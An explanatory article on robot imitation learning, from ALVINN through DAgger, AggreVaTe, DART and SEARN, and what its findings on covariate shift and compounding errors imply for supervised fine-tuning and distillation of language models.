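# What decades of robot imitation learning teach about fine-tuning language models

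## Learning from demonstrations in robots and language models

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of someone who already does the task. Roboticists have used it since the late 1980s, first to steer vehicles and later to control arms and grippers. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, also use it when they take a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on example answers. They call this step supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The procedure is the same in both fields, but roboticists have had much longer to find out how it goes wrong.

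### ALVINN

One of the earliest such systems was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Dean Pomerleau described it in *ALVINN* (1988). The network took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and an 8-by-32 grid of readings from a laser range finder. Its 45 output units represented turns from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the most active one. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads, for which the drawing program could calculate the correct steering. After about half an hour of training, the network could drive the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

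Computer-generated road images worked poorly as training data. They took hours to generate, and a network trained on gentle bends handled sharp ones badly. So in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau trained the network on a person's driving instead, with the camera image as the input and the person's steering direction at that moment as the desired output.

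A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so every recorded image shows the road from there, and the data contain no example of steering back from the verge. When the network drives alone, it will sometimes stray and have to steer from a view that was not in its training data. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, considered having the driver swerve on purpose. But swerving in traffic is dangerous, and the network would have learned to swerve off the road as well as to return, unless someone switched the learning off for each swerve and back on for the return.

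Pomerleau's software instead made 14 shifted copies of each camera image, seven as if the van were further to the left and seven as if it were further to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres. The driver's steering was correct only for the original image, so the software also calculated the arc that would take the van from each shifted position to the point the driver had been heading for, two or three seconds up the road. With these extra images, five minutes of data from a person driving at 4 miles per hour was enough to train the network to drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in the training data. Later ALVINN networks drove at up to 55 miles per hour.

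Those recoveries came from a geometric model that assumed flat ground and a known camera position, not from the driver's demonstrations. In one version, shifting an image created a smear at its edge, and the length of the smear correlated with the correct steering. The network learned to rely on the smear, which real camera images lack, and drove poorly. Filling in the edge more realistically cut the steering error on test images by 37%.

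### The same procedure under two names

ALVINN is a *policy*, meaning a rule (here a trained model) that picks the next action based on what it has observed so far. The camera image is the *state* and the steering direction is the *action*. The human driver is the *expert* and the network is the *learner*. A *rollout* is one episode in which a policy acts and its actions determine the states that follow. The *horizon* is the number of decisions in that episode. ALVINN could process 25 images a second, so two minutes of driving has a horizon of 3,000.

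*Behaviour cloning* is the most direct way to get a policy from an expert. Record the states the expert visited and the actions the expert took there, then fit the policy to those pairs by ordinary supervised learning. If π(a | s) is the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s, the learner is the policy with the smallest value of

loss(π) = − Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over every pair (s, a) in the expert's recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write cloning in this form and point out that the same formula underlies language models that write one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. The formula contains no reward and no term for what the learner does when it acts on its own.

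To get supervised fine-tuning, one only has to change what the letters stand for.

| | ALVINN | Language model writing an answer | Language model working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Camera image | Prompt plus the tokens so far | Task plus all earlier turns and their results |
| Action | Steering direction | Next token | Next turn, with its reasoning and command |
| Expert | Human driver | Human writer or stronger model | Human or stronger model |
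| Horizon | Steering decisions in one drive | Tokens in the answer | Turns in the task |

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the token version formally and arrives at the loss above, but with an average instead of a sum. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives an equally literal example of the agent version, for a model that operates graphical interfaces. Each training example is a single step, in which the model receives the instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and learns to reproduce a given response.

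Language-model developers have known about the connection for some time. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based web browser, and they called this step "behavior cloning". The two fields have since begun to share models. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) surveys robot policies that connect the knowledge in pretrained vision and language models directly to movements.

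### Covariate shift

Supervised learning works best when the cases a model handles later resemble the ones it trained on. This is often a fair assumption for a program that labels photographs, since its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. A policy's actions, however, affect which states it encounters next. Stanford's *Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture slides, notes that the distribution of states under the expert therefore differs from the distribution under the learned policy, a difference known as *covariate shift*.

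If ALVINN were trained without the shifted pictures, it might steer a little too straight in a left-hand bend, leaving the van half a metre nearer the right-hand verge. The road would then appear in a part of the image where no training picture had it, so the next steering command would be less reliable, and a bad one would take the van further off course. Such errors can compound, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

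Something similar can happen to a language model. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned coding agents on transcripts of a stronger model repairing software. In one rollout, the student spent its first 29 turns trying and failing to find the bug. The code may hardly change in those turns, but the state does, because a language model takes the whole history as input at each turn. By turn 30, the student is continuing a long record of failed searching, unlike the histories it was trained to continue.

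Lauffer and colleagues also measured the drift. They ran each model 50 times on ten programming problems, converted the history at every turn into a vector, and compared the students' vectors with the expert's. The gap dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Different samples of the expert's own transcripts stayed close together throughout, so transcript length alone doesn't explain the growing gap. The experiment shows that the shift occurs in text, though ten problems is a small sample. It doesn't show how much harm the shift does, because the distance between two texts doesn't measure how badly the student acts in the unfamiliar one.

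Some developers already try to fix this problem. The Xiaomi model's training data include corrected versions of actions the model got wrong, so that it learns to recover from erroneous states. Pomerleau used shifted pictures for the same purpose.

### Log loss and the two KL divergences

The quantity inside the sum, −log π(a | s), is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.61 for 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Minimising the total picks the policy under which the expert's recorded actions would have been most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

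This is a rather strict standard for text. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes each example as a target that puts all the probability on the token the expert wrote, even where another word would have worked equally well. The policy learns to divide its probability among acceptable options only from many examples in which experts chose differently.

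How it divides that probability depends on the loss, and the standard tool for describing this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and swapping p and q can change its value. Let p be the expert and q the learner. The *forward* KL, KL(p ‖ q), averages over what the expert does. It equals the average log loss minus a term that depends only on the expert, so minimising log loss also minimises forward KL. The *reverse* KL, KL(q ‖ p), averages over what the learner does.

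*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury et al., 2019) illustrates the difference with an expert who passes a tree on the left or right with equal probability. Suppose the expert goes left 49% of the time, right 49% and straight at the tree 2%. Suppose also that the learner cannot reproduce these frequencies exactly and is limited to two policies, one spread out and one committed to the left.

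| | Left | Straight | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Spread-out learner | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Committed learner | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |

The spread-out learner scores much better on forward KL, even though it hits the tree four times in ten. The committed learner scores badly because of a single term, 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01) = 1.91, which is large because the expert often goes right and the learner almost never does. The ranking is reversed under reverse KL. The spread-out learner then has the large term, 0.40 × log(0.40/0.02) = 1.20, because it often hits the tree and the expert hardly ever does. The committed learner's largest term is only 0.68, which comes from going left twice as often as the expert.

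A learner that matched the expert exactly would score zero on both measures, so the choice between them matters only when the learner can't do this. The racing-car learner that Ke and colleagues describe could produce only one bell-shaped spread of steering angles, so it drove between the two routes and into the obstacle. A language model gives every token its own probability, so in a single step it can represent "left or right" without giving probability to anything in between. It is more likely to fail to match the expert in other situations, for instance when a small student model has to imitate a much larger one.

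Even a policy that represents both options can have trouble settling on one. Pomerleau found that at a fork in the road, ALVINN's row of output units often produced two peaks, one for each branch. The commanded direction then tended to oscillate between them.

For robots, *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) therefore favours reverse KL as the safer choice, although the learner then shows less variety than the expert. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) hypothesises that committing to one option helps most when demonstrations are few. Reverse KL is harder to use in practice. Forward KL needs only recordings, whereas reverse KL needs the learner to act and some way to estimate how probable its actions would have been for the expert. In language-model training, a teacher model can supply those probabilities.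 *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) includes on-policy distillation, a method of this kind, in its comparison.

### Where fine-tuning sits

Supervised fine-tuning is a short stage that follows pretraining. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats both stages as next-token prediction, with fine-tuning using a much smaller and better dataset. By that reasoning, pretraining is also behaviour cloning, and the experts are everyone who wrote the text.

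*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 100 billion more weighted towards science and reasoning. The model next went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, in which it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The last two stages were reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, and then on-policy distillation. The order can vary, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists distillation before reinforcement learning. An older recipe, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls canonical, had three steps: fine-tune on demonstrations, train a reward model on human rankings of the model's answers, then optimise the policy against that reward model.

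According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the imitation stage mostly teaches the form of the task, such as the format in which an agent has to call its tools. Imitation can teach whatever people can demonstrate, but not what they can only judge, and at best it makes the learner as good as the demonstrator. The WebGPT results are consistent with this limit, even though human raters preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. That model combined imitation with a reward model, trained on human preferences, that picked the best of several sampled answers.

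The later stages complicate any comparison with robots because reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation both train a model on states it reached by itself, which cloning doesn't do. A fault in a finished chatbot may therefore come from the cloning stage, from a later stage that failed to repair it, or from neither. Experiments that compare training stages side by side provide the evidence most directly relevant to the robotics results.

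For language models, the first question is what roboticists established about errors that build up and about remedies such as DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the learner reached. The second is which of those findings hold for text, where a wrong word causes no physical damage and a later sentence can correct it. The third is which safety failures, such as harmful behaviour in a situation nobody demonstrated, occur in both settings.

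## The case that errors compound and the learner needs correction on its own mistakes

About twenty years after ALVINN, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell, also at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how much harm covariate shift can do in the worst case. They also proposed a remedy in which the learner acts and the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches. Unlike Pomerleau's shifted images, this method needs no model of the road.

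Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, makes the argument with a racing game. A person drives some laps, a program fits a linear rule from screen image to steering angle, and the rule then drives the kart off the track. Bagnell attributes the failure to covariate shift, with each steering error making the next one more likely, and rules out the usual explanations. A linear rule is good enough for this track, and the rule hasn't merely memorised the recordings, because its error on recordings kept out of training is close to its error on the rest. Even a very large set of recordings doesn't fix the problem. Bagnell concludes that nobody learns to drive just by watching, and that a learner has to try and then be told what it did wrong.

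### Why one slip can cost T²ε

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that a cloned policy's total error can grow with the square of the horizon. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) compared this result with a better bound for learners that train on the states they reach themselves.

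Suppose each step of a task has a cost between 0 and 1. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π over T steps, and let π* be the expert's policy. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the learner picks a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. A test on held-out recordings estimates ε. Deriving the bound then takes four steps.

1. Let ε_t be the learner's error rate at step t on the expert's states. These rates average ε, so over T steps they add up to Tε.
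2. Until its first slip, the learner has done everything the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states. The probability that the first slip comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t.
3. After that slip the learner may be in a state that the recordings don't cover, and its error rate there could be anything. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T.
4. Multiplying the probability of each slip by its worst cost and adding up gives at most T × Tε.

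The learner's expected total loss satisfies J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε, where π is the learner's policy, π* is the expert's, T is the number of steps, and ε is the learner's error rate on states the expert visits. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the learner's loss could exceed the expert's by as much as 10. An image classifier with the same error rate would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 photographs.

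The third step of the argument is rather pessimistic, because a mistake near the end can affect only the few steps that remain. If the errors are spread evenly over time, the sum is about half of T²ε. But some problems reach the full bound. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper contains an example in which the learner's cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. A learner would have this cost if it could make an error only on the first step, with probability Tε, and that error led to a cost of 1 at every step.

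Ross and colleagues credit another example to Kääriäinen (2006), and this one involves no robot. A program learns to predict the next item in a sequence, and during training it always sees the correct previous item. At test time it sees its own previous output instead. Its expected number of mistakes over T items can then be

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2.

This formula applies, for example, to a string of zeros and ones in which each symbol should repeat the one before. The learner breaks the rule with probability ε at each step. After one slip, it repeats the wrong symbol until a second slip corrects it. The probability of being wrong at step t is therefore [1 − (1 − 2ε)^t]/2. With ε = 0.001, this probability rises from 0.001 at the first step to 0.091 at the hundredth. Adding up the probabilities for all the steps gives the formula.

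| Steps | Expected mistakes if errors were independent (Tε) | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Worst-case bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

At 100 steps the learner makes 47 times as many mistakes as you would expect from its test score. The number of mistakes grows almost quadratically at first, then more slowly, since this learner can't be wrong much more than half the time. The example is extreme because the learner predicts each symbol from only the one before it, so it has no way to detect that it went wrong.

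For many tasks, setting T to the full length of the task overstates how much errors compound. Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can spread. A day's drive involves many steering decisions, but a wobble in the morning doesn't affect the driving that afternoon.

### Recoverability and the uTε bound

A better bound is available if the learner has a low error rate, now written ε, on the states it reaches by itself. Let Q*(s, a) be the total future penalty if the policy takes action a in state s and the expert takes every action after that. A wrong action increases this penalty by Q*(s, a) minus the value of Q* for the expert's action in s. Ross and colleagues write u for an upper limit on this increase.

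Their proof compares a series of imaginary runs. In the first run the expert takes all T steps, at cost J(π*). In the second the learner takes the first step and the expert the rest, in the third the learner takes two steps, and so on until the learner takes all of them, at cost J(π). Neighbouring runs differ in a single decision, which comes in a state that the learner reached. The learner disagrees with the expert there with probability ε on average, and a disagreement costs at most u because the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up the T differences gives

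J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

When u is small, the expert can recover from any single mistake at little added cost, a property called *recoverability*. If a steering error in a wide lane adds at most 3 to the total cost when the expert corrects it, then 100 steps at an error rate of 0.001 add at most 0.3. On a road beside a cliff, one wrong turn can ruin every remaining step, so u is as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) uses μ for this limit and notes that interaction with the expert can need far fewer samples than cloning when μ is much smaller than the horizon.

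However, an expert's ability to recover from mistakes doesn't help a cloned policy whose training data contained no recoveries. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* with three small artificial problems, in which the expert can undo a mistake in one step, in k steps, or never. Cloning's total error can be on the order of T²ε in all three. When recovery takes k steps, a learner that is corrected in the states it reaches itself can reduce this to kTε. When recovery is impossible, correction does no better than cloning.

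The two bounds use the same letter for different error rates. A cloned policy's test score measures its error rate on the expert's states, which can be tiny even when its error rate on the states it reaches itself is large. Lowering the error rate on those states requires training on them, but they depend on the policy, which doesn't exist until training is over.

### Forward training, SMILe and DAgger

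Ross and Bagnell's first solution was *forward training*, which trains a separate policy for each time step. The first policy learns from the expert's opening moves. The trainer then runs that policy for one step, lets the expert take over, and trains a second policy on what the expert does next. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of state it will have to act in, including states that result from earlier policies' mistakes. But a drive of 3,000 steering decisions would need 3,000 policies, and none of them would be usable until the last one was trained.

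Their second method, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), produces a random mixture of policies. At the start, the expert makes every decision. In each round, the trainer fits a new policy to the expert's choices in the states that the current mixture visits, then moves a little of the expert's share of the decisions to the new policy. After n rounds the expert's share is (1 − α)^n, which for α = 0.1 is about 12% after 20 rounds. At the end, the trainer drops the expert and scales up the remaining shares. The mixture still contains the early policies, so a bad one sometimes makes the decision.

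DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), from the 2011 paper, yields a single ordinary policy. It works like this.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any initial policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form an acting policy π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each step the expert controls the action with probability β_i, and the learner does so otherwise.
3. Run π_i for one or more episodes of T steps and record the states it visits.
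4. Ask the expert for the right action in every one of those states.
5. Add these pairs of states and actions to D.
6. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert's labels in line 4 don't depend on who was in control. If the learner steers towards the verge, the expert labels the view of the verge with a turn back to the road, but the kart carries on towards the verge.

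The first few policies have seen little data and may reach states that a better policy would never visit, so labels for those states are partly wasted. The mixing parameter β is meant to reduce this waste. Setting β₁ = 1 makes the first round plain behaviour cloning. The simplest version then sets β to zero for every later round, and Ross and colleagues write that this often works best. β can also be reduced gradually, for instance to a half in the second round and a quarter in the third. The theory only requires that the average of the β values approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

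Line 6 uses the old data as well as the new. Bagnell's practical reason is that this stops the learner from forgetting situations it has already mastered. A policy trained only on the latest round might learn to steer away from the verge but get worse at driving in the middle of the road. It would then make different mistakes in the next round.

The old data also matter for the proof, which treats the rounds as a problem in *online learning*, where a program must make each choice before receiving its score. In round i, the score of π̂_i is its loss on the states it reaches itself. DAgger picks the policy that would have done best on all rounds so far, a strategy called Follow-the-Leader. For certain loss functions, this strategy has *no regret*, meaning that over many rounds its average loss is hardly worse than that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight.

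Let ε_N be the average loss of that best single policy. If the N policies have an average loss close to ε_N, each on its own states, then at least one of them must have a loss that low or lower. This is the kind of policy the second bound needs. With unlimited samples in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger therefore finds a policy with

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant.

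According to Bagnell, the guarantee is that either the growing dataset becomes too hard for the learner to fit, or one of the policies matches the expert with only about Tε mistakes. That policy may not be the last one, but in practice the last is usually good enough.

### AggreVaTe and the cost of each action

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem with a car on a road beside a cliff. A learner that only counts disagreements might do well by driving off the cliff at once, because after the car goes over the edge the expert just keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate.

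Their algorithm AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) replaces the expert's label with a measured cost. In each episode the learner acts up to a randomly chosen step, tries an action there, and hands over to the expert for the rest. The trainer records the cost the expert then incurs. As in DAgger, these records accumulate over the rounds, and each new policy learns to choose actions that leave the expert with a low remaining cost. Suppose that cost would be 2 after steering left, 3 after going straight and 50 after steering right over the edge. DAgger counts going straight and steering right as one mistake each, while AggreVaTe counts going straight as 1 worse than steering left and steering right as 48 worse.

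The resulting bound is again linear in T, and it has no separate factor u because its error term is already in units of cost. But the data are harder to collect. An episode of DAgger produces a label for every step, whereas an episode of AggreVaTe produces the cost of only one action, and someone has to be able to measure that cost. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) remark in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that it is unclear how to estimate such values when the learner sees no rewards. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deeply AggreVaTeD* that the method also works with neural networks if a good source of costs exists.

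AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert is much better than the learner can ever be. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short, narrow road between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert handles the narrow road easily, so the measured costs favour it. The learner therefore takes the narrow road and falls off, even though it could have managed the safe one.

### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person demonstrated the steering on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. Every method trained the same kind of linear rule, which set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. DAgger and SMILe each ran for 20 rounds, and each round was one lap, or about 1,000 data points.

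With plain cloning, more laps from the expert brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike and none of them contained a recovery. Bagnell reports that the cloned policy fell three to four times per lap. SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and had stopped falling by the fifteenth. The comparison is convincing on the main point because the methods used the same kind of learner and differed in where the labelled states came from. However, the game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall, so mistakes during training did little harm.

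In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each move. The learner saw only a coarse grid of Mario's surroundings, plus some recent history, and chose which of four buttons to press. Again the cloned policy stopped improving as the expert's data grew. It often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped from a good distance away and its recordings never showed what to do when touching one. DAgger's early policies got stuck there too, but the planner then labeled those positions with the moves it would make, and later policies learned to get out.

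The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. With the simplest setting of β, DAgger's policies covered 2,980 units on average, and halving β every round raised this to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suspect that the simplest setting filled the dataset with near-identical records of Mario stuck in one place, whereas a little help from the expert got him unstuck and into other situations. Learning was much slower when β fell by only a tenth each round.

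The third task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using each predicted letter as an input to the next prediction. This is closer to what a language model does than either game, because the learner's actions change only its own record of earlier outputs. The dataset had about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters.

| Training method | Characters correct |
|---|---|
| Each letter on its own | 82% |
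| Cloning, with the correct previous letter as input | 83.6% |
| DAgger, with the learner's own previous letter as input | 85.5% |

DAgger removed about an eighth of the cloned policy's errors, a modest gain compared with the kart that stopped falling off the track. Compounding was mild here, plausibly because the words average only eight letters and the policy always sees the image of the current letter, so a wrong guess about the previous one does limited damage. A language model writing a long answer takes many more steps and has no comparable image of the right next word, so this result doesn't reliably predict whether it would gain more or less.

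DAgger also worked outside games. Bagnell describes a small drone that learned from a human pilot to dodge trees in dense forest, using only features of its camera images, and flew nearly as well as the pilot. Most of its remaining failures happened when it avoided one tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next. Corrections couldn't fix this, because the learner had no memory of what had left its view.

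### What the bounds assume

All the interactive methods assume an expert who can give the right action in any state the learner reaches. This is easy for a planning program, but a person has to name the correct steering at speed while the learner's steering takes effect. In *How to Guide Your Learner*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn that labels are likely to get worse when the person isn't in control and can't feel the result of each action, so some later methods let the person take over the controls. The linear bound also needs a small u, which Liu and colleagues consider unrealistic in tasks where a single mistake can have severe consequences, and a guarantee would be most useful in those tasks.

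The guarantee is also useful only if ε_N is small. If no policy available to the learner can fit both the expert's smooth driving and the recoveries, DAgger will find the best compromise, which may still be bad. The no-regret property has been proved only for fairly simple learners, such as linear predictors, and not for neural networks, although Bagnell reports that the method is remarkably effective even where the conditions don't strictly hold.

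The T²ε bound takes ε as given, which is its most disputable assumption. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the easiest, the learner can represent the expert exactly, so more data pushes ε towards zero and leaves no errors to compound. They found that cloning came close to the expert on most of the simulated tasks commonly used as benchmarks, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy to show the problem. In the hardest, the learner can't represent the expert and reaches some states that the expert never visits, which makes interaction unavoidable.

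Some tasks fall between these cases because the expert visits all the learner's states, but more rarely. If no state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert, the performance gap between cloning and the expert is at most the smaller of CuTε and T²ε. An expert who often drifts and recovers may therefore be a better teacher than a perfect one. Spencer and colleagues think that many real tasks are of this kind, and that a simulator and the existing demonstrations could then replace further questions to the expert.

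Foster and colleagues have since argued that the error of cloning with log loss grows no faster with the horizon than that of interactive learning, provided the learner can represent the expert. Viano and colleagues accept this and look for the benefit of interaction in cases where the learner can't.

### Cheaper substitutes for an expert on call

Roboticists have also looked for ways to put recoveries into the training data without asking an expert about every state. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia mounted three cameras behind a car's windscreen, one in the centre and one on each side. The left camera records roughly what the central one would see if the car were too far to the left, and the right camera does the same for the other side. Software changed the steering label for each image from the side cameras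 to one that would bring the car back to its proper position in two seconds.

This is ALVINN's shifted-image method, but with real pictures for two of the shifts. For positions in between, and for a car pointing in the wrong direction, the software had to distort the nearest camera's image, assuming the ground was flat. It chose the size of each shift at random, with twice the spread the group had measured in human drivers.

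Bojarski and colleagues trained a network on about 72 hours of recorded driving, and it steered using only the central camera. On a typical trip in New Jersey it steered for about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads, and it covered ten miles of a divided highway without human intervention. They state that a car trained only on the human recordings would slowly drift off the road, but they report no test of such a network. The 98% is therefore evidence that the whole method worked, but it doesn't measure how much the side cameras contributed.

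Side cameras suit driving, where a displaced view is easy to photograph and the way back is easy to calculate. Neither is easy for a robot arm in a cluttered cupboard. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead keeps the expert in control and adds small random errors to each command as the person steers the robot. The person has to correct for these errors, so the recordings contain recoveries. Pomerleau had rejected deliberate swerves partly because the network would learn to swerve as well. DART avoids this by training the robot on the person's commands without the added noise.

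Ideally, the noise would make the demonstrations stray roughly as far as the trained robot will, but nobody knows how far that is before training. DART therefore collects some demonstrations, trains a provisional policy, and measures how the policy's commands differ from the person's. It adjusts the size and direction of the noise to match those differences, scales it to a guess at the final robot's error, and collects more demonstrations. Noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, did poorly in simulation.

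Laskey and colleagues found that DART performed as well as DAgger on four simulated walking and running robots. On the most complex, a humanoid with 17 controls, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time, because DAgger retrained its policy after every demonstration. During data collection, DART's disturbed expert scored 5% below its normal level, while the policies that DAgger ran scored over 80% below it. This difference would matter more outside simulation, where a fall could break a real humanoid.

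They then had four people teach a real robot to push groceries aside until it had a clear path to a bottle of mustard. Each person gave 10 undisturbed demonstrations and then 30 more for each method. The robot succeeded 49% of the time when trained by cloning and 79% when trained with DART. With twice as much noise, success fell to 72%, perhaps because the disturbances made it harder to demonstrate well. The study was small, with four teachers and one task, but the gain was large and required no expert labelling of the robot's own mistakes. Laskey and colleagues add that noise would bring no improvement if the robot could represent the person's policy perfectly and had enough data, which they thought unlikely in practice.

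## Correcting a language model on text and actions it produced itself

Two years before DAgger, language researchers had SEARN, a method for training a program on its own mistakes. Daumé, Langford and Marcu designed it for outputs with many parts, such as a part-of-speech tag for every word in a sentence (*Search-based Structured Prediction*, 2009). A program can assign these tags from left to right, using the earlier ones as clues. Daumé and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of how badly this can go when the program has trained only on correct earlier tags.

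### SEARN

SEARN works like this.

1. Start with a policy that reads the correct answers in the training data. For any half-finished output, mistakes included, it picks the next choice that leads to the lowest final loss.
2. Run the current policy on every training example and record the states it passes through.
3. In each state, try every possible choice, let the current policy finish the output, and measure the final loss. A choice costs as much as its loss exceeds that of the best choice.
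4. Train a classifier to pick choices with low costs.
5. Form a new policy that uses the classifier with probability β and the old policy otherwise.
6. Repeat until the answer-reading policy hardly ever acts, then remove it.

SMILe later used the same gradual handover, and AggreVaTe used similar costs, except that AggreVaTe has the expert finish each attempt. SEARN's guarantee is also close to linear in the number of steps T. The final policy's loss exceeds that of the answer-reading policy by at most

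2Tℓ ln T + (1 + ln T)c/T,

where ℓ is the classifiers' average loss and c is the highest possible loss for an example, averaged over examples. The proof needs 2T³ ln T rounds, which is about 48,000 for a 20-word sentence. Daumé and colleagues call this pessimistic and choose β by testing on held-out data.

Two of the steps are hard to carry over to free text. The first is trying every choice, which takes 800 completions for a 20-word sentence with 40 possible tags, but about 89,000 for a ten-word caption with a vocabulary of 8,857 words. The second is finding the best next choice after a mistake. This is easy in tagging, because the correct tag for the fifth word is the same whatever tag the program gave the fourth, but harder in translation, because the right fifth word depends on the four words already written.

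### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) tried a much less demanding method in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Before each prediction in training, the network receives either the previous word of the reference text or the word it has just produced, chosen at random. Early in training the network's own words are close to random, so the method nearly always uses the reference word. It uses the network's words more often as the network improves. In both cases the network learns to predict the next word of the reference.

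Suppose the reference caption is "A man is riding a horse" and the network has written "A man rides". Scheduled sampling has no expert to consult, so it still uses the next word in the reference, "riding", as the label, which trains the network to write "A man rides riding". DAgger would ask an expert how to continue "A man rides" and use the answer, "a", as the label.

The method still improved image captions. It raised the score on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with captions written by people, from 28.8 to 30.6, and helped Bengio and colleagues win a captioning competition in 2015. A network that always saw its own words in training scored only 11.2. When the coin flips inserted random dictionary words instead of the network's own, the score was 29.2. Random words gave about a fifth of the gain on BLEU-4 and more than half of it on a second measure, CIDEr. So part of the benefit came from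 practice with disturbed input of any kind, much as with DART's noise, rather than from the network's own mistakes.

The mismatched labels also cause a deeper problem. Ferenc Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling is *inconsistent*, meaning that even unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network wouldn't lead to the right answer. The proof uses sequences of two symbols. Suppose half of all training texts are "hot soup" and half are "cold beer", and let ε be the probability that the network sees the reference's first word. When it does see that word, "hot" always comes with the label "soup". When it samples "hot" itself, the reference may be either text, so the label is "soup" only half the time. The best the network can do on this objective is to write "soup" after "hot" with probability

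ε + (1 − ε)/2.

Ordinary training, where ε = 1, gets this right. At ε = 0.5 the network writes "hot beer" a quarter of the time. At ε = 0 it does so half the time, because it has learned which words are common in second place and ignores the first word. Huszár guesses that the captioning system did well because its training stopped before it reached that point.

Huszár also argued that a model meant to produce realistic text should minimise reverse KL. This requires probabilities that a collection of human sentences doesn't contain, but a second language model can estimate them.

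### A teacher that can be asked

*Knowledge distillation* trains a small student model to imitate a large teacher, usually so that the resulting model takes less compute to run. In *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the standard version for text, in which the student trains on responses the teacher wrote, is behaviour cloning. They also noted that a teacher model could serve as the expert in DAgger, because it can continue any text, including a student's bad output.

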